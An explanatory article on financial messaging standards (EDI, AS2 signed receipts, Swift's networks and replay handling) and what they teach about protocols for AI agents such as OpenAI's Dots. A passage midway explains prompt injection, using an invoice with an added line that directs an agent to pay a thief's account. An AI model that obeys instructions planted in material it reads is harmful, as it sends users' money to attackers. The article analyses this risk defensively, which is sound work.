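# Financial messaging standards and what they teach about safe communication between AI agents

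## What a messaging standard does and why AI agents need one

A financial messaging standard is a set of rules that separate organisations' computers follow when they send each other business instructions, such as purchase orders, payments and share trades. The rules specify what a message may contain and what each part of it means. Many also specify how the receiver checks where a message came from and what it must send back. Banks have used such standards since the 1970s, and computers act on much of this traffic without a person reading the messages first. In 2024 software companies began to write comparable rules for AI agents, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and later Agent2Agent (A2A). Several decades of experience with the older standards provide evidence about what such rules can prevent.

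A manufacturer's computer sends its bank's computer the instruction "pay 10,000 dollars to this supplier". Before the bank moves any money, it needs to know who sent the instruction, whether anyone altered it on the way, whether it arrived exactly once, and whether the manufacturer should have sent it at all.

Cryptography and careful bookkeeping are good ways to check where a message came from, whether it was altered and whether it is a repeat. But whether the manufacturer should pay depends mostly on facts outside the message: whether the supplier delivered the goods, whether the account number on the invoice belongs to the supplier, and whether the clerk or program that started the payment had permission to spend that much.

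### Proving who wrote a message

The simplest tool is a hash, a short value of fixed length that a computer calculates from a message of any length. Nobody can practically work out the message from its hash. *Guideline for Using Crypto Standards*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how to use a hash to check a message. The sender calculates a hash, H1, and transmits it with the message. The receiver applies the same hash function to the message that arrives and gets H2. If H1 = H2, the receiver can assume that the message has not changed.

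Comparing hashes detects accidental changes to a message, but not tampering by someone who can intercept it, because the hash functions are public. An attacker who changes 10,000 to 90,000 can calculate the hash of the new message and replace the original hash with it.

A message authentication code solves this problem by including a secret key in the calculation. The manufacturer and the bank agree on the key, k, beforehand. The manufacturer calculates a code t = MAC(k, M) from the key and the message M, and sends t along with M. The bank repeats the calculation with its own copy of k and accepts the message if the codes match. A thief who lacks k cannot produce the right code for an altered message. However, each pair of parties needs its own key, so n parties need n(n − 1)/2 keys. NIST calculates that 1,000 parties would need 499,500 keys, each of which two parties must keep secret.

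The shared key has another weakness, which matters more where money is concerned. Suppose the bank pays the 10,000 dollars and the manufacturer then denies having asked for it. The bank produces the message with its valid code. It has good reason to trust that code, since it knows that it did not write the message and only one other party holds k. But a judge cannot tell from the code which party calculated it, and so cannot rule out that a bank employee invented the instruction. The bank may still win, but only on other evidence, such as its logs or the terms of the contract.

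A digital signature uses two keys instead of one. The manufacturer signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and hands out a matching public key that anyone can use to check a signature but not to make one. The bank therefore could not have forged the instruction, and a judge can run the same check the bank ran. The thousand parties now need a thousand key pairs and no shared secrets. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* describes a signature as evidence that the recipient can show to a third party, and calls this property non-repudiation: the signer "cannot easily repudiate the signature at a later time".

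The word "easily" is needed because a valid signature is evidence that the private key was used, but the user may have been the treasurer, a thief who copied the key, or a faulty program with access to it. NIST is similarly cautious. Its *Guideline for Using Cryptographic Standards in the Federal Government* (2020) lists "the support of non-repudiation" as a separate service from checking the source of data and checking that nobody changed it. A signature on the instruction also doesn't show whether the bank received it, which is why trade systems added signed receipts.

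All of this assumes that the bank holds the right public key. If a thief persuades the bank to file the thief's own key under the manufacturer's name, every instruction the thief forges will pass. To prevent this, an organisation that the bank trusts, called a certificate authority, issues a certificate, which is a short, digitally signed document stating that a given public key belongs to a given name until a given date. The bank then needs only the authority's key in advance and can check other keys as they arrive. A certificate only ties a key to a name, so a fraudulent company can hold a valid one.

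### Once and only once

Someone who records the manufacturer's signed instruction can send an identical copy to the bank the next day. The signature will still verify, because the manufacturer did sign the message and nobody altered it. Security engineers call this replay.

The same problem can arise without any dishonesty. Suppose the manufacturer's computer sends the instruction and gets no reply. The instruction may have been lost, or the bank may have paid and its reply may have been lost. Both cases look the same to the sender. Sending the instruction again may result in the supplier being paid twice, for a total of 20,000 dollars, but not sending it again may leave the supplier unpaid.

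The usual solution is to make the operation idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. An instruction to set a credit limit to 10,000 dollars is already idempotent. An instruction to pay 10,000 dollars could move the money twice if repeated, so the manufacturer includes a unique reference, and the bank keeps a list of the references it has already acted on. If the bank receives a reference again, it returns the earlier result and moves no money. The manufacturer's computer can therefore keep resending the same instruction until it gets an answer.

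This works only if the signature covers the reference. Otherwise, a thief could change the reference and pass off the copy as a new instruction. A retry also has to carry the original reference. If a program loses its place and writes a new instruction with a new reference, it will pay twice, because the retry will look just like an instruction to pay a second invoice for the same sum.

### The protocol layer and the endpoints

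Formats, signatures, references and replies belong to the protocol layer, which is the set of shared rules for the format, order, proof and acknowledgement of messages. An acknowledgement is a reply that shows how far a message got. The endpoints are the computers, software and people at either end of the connection that create, approve and act on messages. Three families of standards have the longest record at the protocol layer.

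Buyers and sellers use electronic data interchange (EDI) to send trade documents such as purchase orders, shipping notices and invoices between their computers, and to start payments through their banks, as EDI Basics' *EDI in the Financial Services Industry* explains. X12, a US body that has written EDI formats for more than 40 years, says its formats carry billions of transactions a day.

Swift (formerly written SWIFT), a cooperative of financial institutions, has carried payment instructions between banks since 1977, when its network replaced telex. The banks move the money themselves. According to Swift's *Who we are*, the network now connects more than 12,500 institutions, and FIN, its oldest service, carries more than 53 million messages a day.

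The Financial Information eXchange (FIX) protocol carries orders to buy and sell securities, and reports of the resulting trades, between investors, brokers and trading venues. The investment bank Salomon Brothers and the fund manager Fidelity Investments developed it in the early 1990s for US shares, according to the FIX Trading Community, the non-profit that maintains it.

Swift's *Messaging and Standards* explains that Swift standards define the data elements of each message, their meaning and format, and which of them are compulsory. The standards also set the order of messages and describe what the receiver should do.

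According to the same document, a message is encrypted as it leaves the customer's environment and enters Swift's, and Swift is responsible for it from then until delivery. Before that point, the customer is responsible for it. An intruder who has taken over the manufacturer's payment computer and its keys therefore does not need to break any cryptography, because the computer will authenticate the intruder's instruction just as it would the treasurer's.

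The protocol layer can partly check whether a payment should go out. A message can carry a spending limit or a second person's signature, and the receiver can refuse any payment that exceeds the limit or lacks the signature. This is authorisation, which is permission for a named party to do a given thing within stated limits. It differs from authentication, which checks that a message comes from the party it names. Authorisation is useful, but it tests a payment only against rules written beforehand, so a payment can respect every limit and still go to the wrong account.

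### What changes when an AI agent sends the message

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal with little or no human direction. Such agents now work with ordinary people's accounts and money. OpenAI introduced its Dots on 29 September 2026, and its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe them as "always-on agents". The user gives a Dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own. The Dot keeps working between conversations on its own cloud computer.

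On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay 20 dollars a month. Individuals had previously needed a 100-dollar plan. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on the accounts the user connects. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs 300 dollars less, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

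With the user's permission, a Dot can also fill in saved website logins and, in the United States, check out through ChatGPT Wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). The wallet replaces the card details with a payment token, so the agent never handles the card number and cannot leak it. To approve a purchase, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and completes a security check such as a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

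Shops now find it harder to tell who sent a message. When a Dot logs in with a saved password, the shop receives the same credentials the user would have typed, so the login alone does not reveal whether a person or a program is at work. Steele noted that some retailers ban agents from their sites. But in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI asked websites to make sure they do not block agents by accident, and said that payment and risk systems need to recognise agents' legitimate purchases.

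An AI agent needs some way to show a stranger's computer whom it acts for and what that person has allowed, and the stranger needs to be able to check it. Each shop and each AI company could devise its own method. Trading firms once did much the same, and according to the FIX Trading Community, they generally had to build a custom interface for every counterparty and maintain several proprietary formats. A shared standard would reduce that work.

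AI agents differ from earlier automated senders, though. NIST's *Electronic Data Interchange (EDI)* (1996) defines EDI as an exchange of strictly formatted messages from a predetermined set, which excludes text meant for a human reader to interpret. Computers usually process the messages alone, even though a message such as a purchase order may be legally binding, and people step in only for errors, quality review and special situations. A stock-control program that sends such orders follows rules that a programmer wrote, such as ordering 500 parts when fewer than 200 remain. An auditor can read these rules, even if they are bad ones.

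An agent chooses its actions from free text. "Find me a better deal on my internet bill" does not specify which sites to visit, what to sign or when to stop, so the agent's model fills in the rest. Nobody can list in advance every action such a request might lead to, and the same request may lead to different actions on different days. Even the unique reference on a payment becomes less reliable if the agent restarts the job from the beginning after an interruption.

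The other difference is that text from outsiders can steer an agent. A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider exploits this by placing instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Suppose the manufacturer's agent handles invoices, and one contains an added line telling it to pay a different account. If the agent complies, the bank sends the money to a thief, even though the payment instruction came from the manufacturer, had a valid signature, was not altered and arrived only once.

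Human clerks also fall for forged letters, and invoice fraud is older than computers. An ordinary EDI program is hard to fool this way because it copies the text of a notes field into a database without acting on it. Programming faults have sometimes caused older software to run data as commands, but programmers know how to fix those faults. No comparable fix exists yet for language models, only measures that make the attack less likely to succeed or limit the damage.

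An agent's exposure depends a good deal on who can put text in front of it. OpenAI says only the user can text a Dot, which closes one channel. Other channels are open because the product would be useless without them. A Dot reads web pages and, if the user connects it, the user's inbox. Keverenge reported that Dots will soon have their own email addresses, so users can copy them into scheduling threads with other people.

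The approval screen is the final safeguard for purchases. Whatever the agent has read, a person sees the items and the total before the card is charged, which works as long as the person looks. Steele wrote that OpenAI aims to give agents more control over purchases eventually. As users hand over more of the decision, their protection will depend increasingly on limits they set beforehand and on whether the shop or bank can check those limits.

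## Electronic data interchange: control numbers, acknowledgements and signed receipts

EDI began as a way to send a shipment's paperwork ahead of the goods. X12's *Awards* traces the idea to the Berlin Airlift after the Second World War. Edward Guilbert, the US Air Force colonel who managed the airlift's traffic, decided that a standard description of each cargo had to travel ahead of the aircraft. In the 1960s, while working at the chemical company DuPont, he developed a set of electronic messages for sending cargo information between the company and a tank-truck carrier.

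By 1968 enough railroads, airlines, truckers and shipping lines were using electronic cargo lists to form a Transportation Data Coordinating Committee. In 1975 the committee published the first integrated US standards for all four kinds of transport, with 45 transaction sets, 68 segments and 189 data elements. EDI still uses these terms. A data element is a single item, such as a quantity or a date. A segment is a line of related elements, and a transaction set is a whole business document, such as a purchase order.

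Standards for trade in general came next. The American National Standards Institute chartered the X12 committee in 1979, according to *Guidelines for the Evaluation of Electronic Data Interchange Products* (Garguilo and Markovitz, 1996), although X12 itself dates its accreditation to 1977. One requirement was that the sender know whether and when the other side had received a document. A United Nations working party drew on X12 and a separate European standard to create EDIFACT (Electronic Data Interchange For Administration, Commerce, and Transport), and the International Organization for Standardization adopted its syntax in 1987. The X12 committee planned to move to EDIFACT, but many users saw the switch as a cost with little return. In February 1995 the committee voted to keep developing both standards.

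### The agreement before the first message

Before two companies exchanged their first order, they usually signed a trading partner agreement on paper. One reason was that many countries required a signed document for certain contracts, such as larger sales, and for EDI's first decades it was often unclear whether courts would accept a computer message. The partners therefore promised to treat the messages as binding.

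The standards also left many choices open. In an example from Garguilo and Markovitz, a supplier answering a request for a quotation can put the price at the top of the document or beside each item. A program that looks in only one place may miss it. Industries published conventions to narrow such choices, and partners agreed on which one to follow. The partners also had to settle details such as network addresses, how long to wait for a reply and what a missing reply would mean.

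All this takes time, but it is worthwhile because a manufacturer may order from the same suppliers for years. An AI agent that finds a shop through a web search usually has no such agreement.

### One purchase order in three envelopes

Suppose the manufacturer's stock-control program orders 500 brackets at 20 dollars each. A translator, which converts between a company's own records and EDI, turns the order into X12 transaction set 850. The line for the brackets might read `PO1*1*500*EA*20**VP*BR7~`, which means line 1, 500 units, counted singly, at 20 dollars each, vendor part number BR7. The translator then wraps the order in nested envelopes, each with its own control number.

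| Envelope | First and last segments | Control number | Count in the last segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange: the complete package for one partner | ISA, IEA | 000000905 | 1 functional group |
| Functional group: documents of one type | GS, GE | 417 | 1 transaction set |
| Transaction set: the purchase order | ST, SE | 0001 | 8 segments |

The supplier's software opens these envelopes from the outside in. The ISA segment names the sender and receiver, gives the date and time, and marks the data as test or live. The functional group lets the software route orders to one department and invoices to another.

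Each closing segment repeats the control number from the matching opening segment and adds a count. If a fault cuts the transmission short, the closing segments will be missing. If a line is lost from the order, the supplier's software will count seven segments where the SE segment gives eight.

Like a bare hash, these checks catch accidents but not tampering, since a thief can delete a line and correct the count.

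The order also contains the manufacturer's own purchase order number, say 4501. This number identifies the purchase, not the transmission, so it stays the same if the manufacturer has to resend the order in a new interchange with new control numbers.

### What the replies prove

The first possible reply is the interchange acknowledgement, which X12 calls TA1. The manufacturer can request one by setting a flag in the ISA segment. The TA1 repeats the interchange control number, 000000905, and reports whether the supplier's software accepted the outer envelope, accepted it with errors or rejected it. A code gives the reason, for example that the control numbers in the ISA and IEA segments don't match. A positive TA1 indicates that the envelope arrived without errors, but the software may not have checked the purchase order inside.

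The functional acknowledgement, transaction set 997, reports on the contents of a functional group. It identifies the group by its control number and gives the number of documents the group should contain, the number that arrived and the number the software accepted. It can also give a result for each document. If the software finds a fault, the 997 can identify the segment and the element, so the manufacturer's staff can see, for instance, that the quantity in the sixth segment contains a letter.

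A 997 reports whether a document follows X12's own grammar. A newer version, the 999, can also report breaches of an industry's convention, such as a missing field that the convention requires even though it is optional in X12. US health insurers use the 999 for this purpose.

Neither reply indicates whether the order makes business sense. The order still passes if someone at the manufacturer typed 5,000 instead of 500, or if the supplier stopped making brackets last year.

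A receiver doesn't answer a 997 with another 997, because the two computers would then go on acknowledging each other forever. The supplier therefore gets no confirmation at this level that its acknowledgement arrived. The manufacturer can at least notice that one is overdue, and Garguilo and Markovitz list the reconciliation of acknowledgements among the functions an EDI product may offer. An overdue 997 could mean that the order got lost or that only the reply did. (FIX, the protocol for securities orders, does not acknowledge each message and relies on gaps in the numbering to reveal a loss.)

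Only the purchase order acknowledgement, transaction set 855, gives the supplier's business answer. It refers to order 4501 and accepts it, rejects it or proposes changes, line by line if necessary, such as 300 brackets now and 200 next month, or a price of 22 dollars. If the 855 accepts the order without changes, the manufacturer normally has a contract, depending on the trading partner agreement. An 855 with a new price is closer to a counter-offer, and the manufacturer's program has to distinguish the two. Even an acceptance without changes doesn't show that anyone at the supplier read the order, since a program can produce an 855 from stock levels alone.

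These replies are easy to confuse. In a 997, the code for a correctly formed document is A, for "accepted". If a purchasing program then marks the order as accepted, the manufacturer may wait for brackets that the supplier never agreed to sell.

EDIFACT now makes a similar division, using a message called CONTRL for technical replies and another, ORDRSP, for the supplier's answer to an order. In 1996, Garguilo and Markovitz still counted acknowledgements and security among the functions that X12 had and EDIFACT lacked.

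All of these replies are weak evidence on their own. A plain 855 carries no digital signature, so a supplier that regrets the deal can claim that the manufacturer forged it. Both standards have optional security features, X12.58 and AUTACK, but many companies relied instead on value-added networks, commercial EDI networks that passed messages between the partners and kept logs of what they delivered.

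### A signed receipt over the open Internet

AS2 lets partners send EDI directly to each other over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. Moberg and Drummond (2005), in *Applicability Statement 2 (AS2)*, specified it for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the Internet. The document also has the number RFC 4130. Its central procedure, the "secure transmission loop", works like this for the bracket order:

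1. The manufacturer's AS2 software calculates a hash of the interchange M, h = H(M), and signs it with the manufacturer's private key.
2. The software encrypts the interchange and the signature so that only the supplier can read them.
3. It adds a unique Message-ID and a request for a signed receipt, and sends the package. The manufacturer keeps M, the Message-ID and h.
4. The supplier's software decrypts the package, checks the signature and calculates its own hash, h′, of what arrived. It writes h′ and the Message-ID into a receipt, signs the receipt with the supplier's private key and returns it.
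5. The manufacturer's software checks the supplier's signature and checks that h′ = h.
6. The manufacturer files the receipt with the records from step 3.

The hash ties the receipt to this order. If the receipt contained only the Message-ID, the supplier could admit receiving a message with that ID and claim it was an order for 50 brackets. With the hash, the manufacturer can show a judge the original order, recalculate its hash and point to the same value in the receipt, which is signed with the supplier's key.

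The receipt can come back on the same connection or later on a new one, and it is equally good evidence either way. A new connection helps with large files, because the supplier's software may need longer to process them than the first connection can stay open.

AS2 software must not let its users refuse to send a signed receipt when the sender asks for one, and it must return one even if it can't process the contents of the message. But this rule can't stop a supplier from reading the order and then unplugging the machine before it sends a receipt. Moberg and Drummond let the partners decide what a missing receipt means, but they add that the transaction will probably not be considered valid without a signed receipt if the partners' relationship requires one.

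The result codes in a receipt also need careful reading. If the supplier's software can't decrypt a message, the receipt still has the status "processed", followed by an error code. The standard reserves "failed" for problems that prevent the software from producing a proper receipt. The web server should still report success, because its status code covers only the transfer. A program that checks only the first word of the receipt's status, or only the web server's response, will count an unreadable order as delivered.

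One warning code reads "authentication-failed, processing continued". It exists because some partners agree to process a transaction even when they can't properly authenticate the sender, and to reconcile their records later.

### What a signed receipt is worth

An AS2 sender can leave a message unprotected, encrypt it, sign it or do both, and can ask for no receipt, an unsigned receipt or a signed one. Of these twelve combinations, only a signed and encrypted message with a signed receipt offers the full set of protections. AS2 software has to support all the mechanisms, but partners choose which to use, so two companies' use of AS2 is little evidence of how well they protect their orders.

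Leaving out message encryption may do little harm when partners connect over HTTPS. HTTPS already encrypts the connection, and Moberg and Drummond regard encrypting the message too as redundant. Leaving out signatures matters more. They consider an unsigned receipt weak evidence, and if the original message is unsigned, the sender needs some other way to authenticate itself when it requests a receipt.

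Non-repudiation of receipt means having strong enough evidence that the receiver can't credibly deny getting the message. Moberg and Drummond call it a "legal event" that occurs when the sender has verified the signed receipt and matched the hashes. They describe it as "an outcome of possessing relevant evidence" and not a kind of message. They decline to define its essential properties because they see it as a business or legal requirement that a technical standard can't settle.

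Suppose a supplier denies receiving a manufacturer's order, and the manufacturer has deleted its copy to save space. The manufacturer has a genuine receipt containing a hash, but can't show what was hashed. Even if the manufacturer kept the order, the supplier may argue that someone stole the supplier's private key. Partners can also agree in their contract that an unsigned receipt is sufficient.

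A signed receipt also covers an early stage of the process. Both sample receipts in the standard have disclaimers. A comment in the first states that the receipt doesn't guarantee that the supplier's translator has completely processed or understood the message. The second confirms that the software decrypted the interchange, verified its integrity and authenticated the sender, but adds that the interchange may contain syntax errors and may not have reached the translator. Moberg and Drummond offer the samples only as illustrations, but the disclaimers fit the design, because AS2 software handles the sealed package and can return the receipt before any other program has opened the order.

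The manufacturer could therefore hold a signed receipt for an order that the supplier's translator rejects a minute later. The reply that matters most to the manufacturer, the 855, has the same protection only if the supplier sends it as a separate signed AS2 message. The signature on the order also does not show who at the manufacturer approved the purchase. Signed mandates in newer payment protocols for AI agents address this gap.

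### Repeated messages and self-signed certificates

If the connection fails before the manufacturer's software can read the reply, it should resend the same content with the same Message-ID. The supplier's software should recognise the ID and return its earlier reply. Banks use the same method, called idempotent retry, for payments. The sender may reuse a Message-ID only if the whole message is identical, including the original date.

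The Message-ID doesn't protect against a deliberate replay, though, because it sits in an outer header and the signature covers only the business document and the header that describes its format. A thief could replay the order under a new Message-ID, and the supplier would have to recognize the duplicate from numbers inside the signed part, such as the interchange control number and purchase order number 4501. Moberg and Drummond recommend detecting duplicates by Message-ID or by business identifiers. A supplier who checked only the Message-ID could treat the replay as a new order and end up shipping 1,000 brackets.

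AS2 also doesn't require a certificate authority, so partners can sign their own certificates. Anyone can make a self-signed certificate in any name, so the certificate alone doesn't prove who made it. The supplier trusts the manufacturer's certificate because the two companies exchanged certificates when they set up their partnership. For the same reason, the standard doesn't require software to check the web server's certificate each time it connects.

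This is only as safe as the original exchange. If the partners confirm the certificate's fingerprint (its hash) by telephone, on a number they already know, an outside authority adds little. But a clerk at the supplier might accept a "new certificate" from a forged email. Each new partner also requires the same careful check, which is manageable for a manufacturer with fifty suppliers but impractical for a shop that deals with strangers all day.

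### The 2026 revision of AS2

In April 2025, Debra Petta told the IETF in *Seeking Guidance on Updating RFC 4130 (AS2 Specification)* that AS2 was still widely used but nobody had updated the standard since 2005. Petta leads AS2 testing at Drummond Group, which checks whether different vendors' products work together. An IETF working group has since taken on the update, and Petta has drafted a successor, *AS2 Specification Modernization* (2026).

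The most pressing change is to the hash functions. The 2005 standard recommended SHA-1 and also allowed an older function, MD5. Researchers have shown how to make two different files with the same hash under either function. A dishonest manufacturer could therefore prepare two different orders with the same hash, and the signed receipt would not show which one the supplier received. The draft requires support for SHA-256, a stronger function with no known way to make such a pair. It also requires modern encryption, sets a minimum key length and makes HTTPS the default for new software.

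Petta also turns some of the older advice into firm rules. A retry must use the original Message-ID, and a receiver that detects a repeated ID must not treat the message as new. Partners who use self-signed certificates must confirm them through a separate channel, for example by comparing fingerprints, before doing real business. A company must also use different certificates for its web connection and its AS2 messages, so that someone who steals the key for one can't use it for the other.

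The draft keeps the basic arrangement. It drops the list of twelve combinations, but partners still choose which protections to use. It repeats the 2005 explanation of non-repudiation of receipt almost word for word, and its sample receipts have the same disclaimers.

The working group still disagrees about how much of the old protocol to keep. Under the draft of 29 July 2026, software built to the 2005 standard will remain valid, and the draft includes notes on dealing with partners who still use weak algorithms. Minutes of the IETF's 126th meeting record a preference for a document that describes only the new version with modern cryptography and leaves compatibility to a separate text. Two participants warned that merely discouraging weak algorithms would not pass the IETF's final review. The chairs still had to confirm the decision on the mailing list. The group's charter rules out changes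 that break existing systems unless security or alignment with other standards requires them.

The IETF has not approved the July draft, so the 2005 standard remains in force. Under the IETF's timetable, the working group is due to issue its last call for comments in the final quarter of 2026 and request publication in the second quarter of 2027.

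## SWIFT before 2016: a closed network between banks

AS2 partners connect directly over the open Internet, and each pair decides how well to protect its messages. In the 1970s, by contrast, banks set up one private network for international payments, with one set of rules, and owned it together.

### Telex and the test key

Before Swift, banks sent most international payment instructions by telex, a service that linked teleprinters over public lines. Scott and Zachariadis, in *The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT)* (2014), describe its faults. A line carried about eight characters a second, and one cross-border payment often took more than ten messages. The messages were free text, so clerks had to interpret them and copy the details onto forms. At Citibank in London, a vacuum tube carried these forms between floors. When the tube jammed one busy morning,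 the payments section could not complete any transactions until a chimney sweep cleared it.

To show that a telex was genuine, the sender included a number called a test key. Eric Sepkes, who worked at Citibank in the 1960s, told Scott and Zachariadis that the sender used printed tables to calculate it from details such as the currency and amount. In a simplified example, the tables might list 27 for US dollars and 614 for 10,500, so the sender would add these and type 641. The receiver had the same tables and repeated the sum to check the key.

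A test key was in effect a message authentication code that clerks worked out by hand, with the tables as the secret key. It protected only the details that went into the sum, so if the payee's name was not among them, a thief could change the name and the test key would still be correct.

### A network that its users own

In 1973, 239 banks from 15 countries founded Swift as a cooperative under Belgian law. Banks that use the network more hold more shares, and the shareholders elect Swift's 25 directors.

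Shared ownership helped Swift win members. First National City Bank of New York, now Citibank, had developed its own message format, MARTI. It told its correspondents that from 31 March 1975 it would return any instruction in another format. Many European banks did not want to depend on a competitor's format, and the ultimatum pushed them towards Swift. When Swift started in May 1977, it connected 518 institutions from 22 countries, according to Swift's *Our story*. First National City Bank closed MARTI the same year.

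SWIFT holds no money, so the banks settle a payment by changing the balances of accounts they hold with each other or with a central bank.

### How an instruction moves money

The Global Treasurer's *SWIFT Message MT202 COV* (2009) gives the example of a customer in Brussels who owes 10,500 dollars to a supplier in London for invoice 1234. The customer uses Bank A in Brussels and the supplier uses Bank B in London. Bank A has a dollar account at Bank C in New York, and Bank B has one at Bank D, also in New York. Banks C and D are correspondent banks, which provide local accounts and payment services to banks based abroad.

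Bank A sends two messages. The first, an MT 103, goes to Bank B and identifies the customer, the supplier and the invoice. The second, an MT 202 COV, instructs Bank C to pay 10,500 dollars into Bank B's account at Bank D. Bank C takes the money from Bank A's account and pays Bank D through a US payment system. Bank D adds it to Bank B's account and sends Bank B a confirmation, an MT 910. Bank B can then credit the supplier.

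Bankers call this the cover method. The two messages travel separately, so the MT 103 can arrive while a problem holds up the MT 202 COV. If Bank B credits the supplier straight away, it is short 10,500 dollars until the cover arrives. It can avoid this by waiting for the MT 910.

The alternative is the serial method, in which Bank A sends the MT 103 to Bank C and each bank passes the instruction to the next along with the money. Most commercial payments use this method, according to the Payments Market Practice Group (PMPG), a body of payment specialists.

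Under the cover method, banks used to send a plain MT 202 to New York. It had no fields for the customer or the supplier, so Banks C and D couldn't check those names against sanctions lists. The Global Treasurer reports that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, some institutions were suspected of altering or omitting details to avoid detection. The MT 202 COV added the missing fields, but a bank that wanted to hide a customer could still enter a false name.

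### From shared keys to certificates

Swift's first engineers wanted something stronger than test keys. Their computers were too weak to encrypt messages, so they wrote an algorithm that calculated a check value from selected fields, such as the amount and the payee's name.

The calculation used a secret key shared by two banks. Banks exchanged these keys on paper at first and later through an electronic system called Bilateral Key Exchange. A bank needed a separate key for each correspondent, and a large bank could have hundreds of correspondents.

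Swift planned to start replacing the shared keys with digital signatures in 2007, according to Finextra's *Swift to introduce PKI security for FIN*. Swift runs the certificate authority, so a bank no longer has to agree on a secret with each correspondent. In a dispute, a bank can rely on the other side's signature and ask Swift for the message's history, including the sender, sending time and any delivery attempts.

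Each bank keeps its private keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that does the signing. It can be a box on the bank's network, a card or a USB token. A thief can't get the keys by copying the files on the bank's computer, but can still get the module to sign false instructions by taking over the bank's software.

### Deciding who may send a message

Under the shared-key system, a bank could receive authenticated payment instructions only from banks it had exchanged keys with. With certificates, any member could check any other member's signature, so banks needed a separate way to refuse messages from members they didn't deal with. In 2009 the Relationship Management Application (RMA) replaced Bilateral Key Exchange for this purpose.

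Bank B must authorise Bank A before Bank A can send its MT 103. One employee at Bank B creates the authorisation, a second approves it, and Bank B sends it to Bank A over Swift. Bank A's software blocks messages to any bank that has not granted an authorisation. To receive messages from Bank B, Bank A must grant its own authorisation.

A more detailed version, RMA Plus, lets a bank specify message types, so Bank B could accept letters of credit but not payments from a particular correspondent. Neither version limits the amount of a payment or restricts who may receive it. A thief who takes over Bank A's terminal can therefore use every authorisation that other banks have granted to Bank A.

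Old authorisations make this worse. Swift's *RMA and RMA Plus*, published in July 2016, explains that the aim in 2009 was to authorise as many counterparties as possible. Many banks then failed to update their lists when business relationships ended, and some did not know how many unused authorisations they had. Swift warned that unused authorisations created a risk of fraud. By then it had added a central check that blocks traffic from a bank within 15 minutes of acknowledging that a correspondent has revoked its authorisation.

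### Following one transfer through the network

Bank A's MT 103 has the payment reference 090525/123COV. When Bank A sends it through FIN, Swift's main messaging service at the time, the message also gets a six-digit input sequence number, say 000451. The sequence number, the date, Bank A's address and the session number together form a reference for that one transmission.

FIN checks the format before it accepts the message. If the currency code is missing, for example, FIN returns a negative acknowledgement (NAK) with an error code. Bank A corrects the message and resends it, and Bank B never receives the faulty version. In EDI, the trading partner often does this check after receiving the faulty document.

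If the format is correct, FIN returns a positive acknowledgement (ACK), stores the message and puts it in a queue for Bank B. According to Swift's glossary, an ACK does not mean that its issuer accepts the business content. The ACK comes before delivery, so Bank A still doesn't know whether Bank B has the message.

FIN gives the message an output sequence number at each delivery attempt. If Bank B receives numbers 000882 and 000884, it can tell that 000883 is missing. When a message arrives, Bank B's software sends FIN its own acknowledgement.

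Bank A can request a delivery notification, which gives the date and time of delivery. It can also ask to be warned if FIN has not delivered an urgent message within 15 minutes or a normal one within 100 minutes. According to Microsoft's *FIN Response Types*, the warning means that Swift has no indication that the other bank received the message. The message may still arrive later, so Bank A should not respond by making a new payment.

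Either the sending bank or FIN can create a duplicate. If the line fails after Bank A sends the MT 103 but before it gets an ACK, Bank A sends the message again, marked with a Possible Duplicate Emission trailer. The trailer's format, given in Microsoft's *System Trailers*, has room for the time and reference of the earlier attempt. If FIN tries to deliver the message but can't confirm that it arrived, FIN sends it again, marked with a Possible Duplicate Message trailer.

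Neither mark shows whether the message is a duplicate. The first copy may have been lost, in which case Bank B should act on the second, so Bank B has to check whether it has already processed 090525/123COV. FIN provides reports that help with this, but Swift's glossary states that the task "remains the user's responsibility".

If a clerk at Bank A sees no ACK and re-enters the payment as a new one, Bank B gets no warning that it may be a duplicate.

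### Where Swift's responsibility ended

Before 2016, Swift secured the network, and each bank secured its own terminals and staff. Each bank decided who could log in to its payment computer, which other computers could connect to it, and who had to approve a transfer. Swift supplied security devices and software that could require two people to approve a transfer, and it passed on security advice. It had no general scheme for making banks prove they used these well.

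Part of the reason is that only Bank A could find out whether its customer had really ordered the payment and had the money for it. Swift carried the message but knew neither the customer nor the account.

Supervision was divided in the same way. Banks answered to their own national supervisors. No supervisor regulated Swift directly, because it was neither a bank nor a payment system. From 1998, however, the central banks of the Group of Ten countries oversaw it jointly, led by Belgium's. They focused on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of Swift's own service, and on whether a failure there could spread through the financial system. An outside auditor also tested Swift's controls every year.

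Swift's worst failures probably reinforced this focus. In June 1991 a fault cut off banks across Europe, and those in the UK could not reconnect until nearly four in the afternoon. Some missed the deadline for UK clearing. That September a request to review undelivered messages triggered a software bug that blocked confirmations for urgent transactions and disrupted the network for seven hours. Afterwards, Swift set out to raise its availability from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent, which cuts the permitted downtime from about 53 minutes a year to about five.

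Ownership may also have mattered. The banks controlled Swift's board, so any rule about how they ran their own computers would have needed their support.

Swift's lack of information is a good reason to leave the approval of each payment to the banks, but a weaker reason to set no minimum security standard for their terminals, because one bank's poor security exposed others. Bank C would pay out on a properly authenticated message from Bank A even if Bank A had poorly secured the computer that sent it. Swift introduced compulsory security rules for members only after thieves used Bangladesh Bank's terminals to send payment instructions in February 2016.

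### The move to ISO 20022

Swift has since replaced the MT formats for payment messages with ISO 20022, an international standard for financial messages. The MT formats allowed banks to put a name and address in a few lines of free text, while ISO 20022 lets them put each item in a labelled field. The customer transfer, formerly an MT 103, is now a message called pacs.008.

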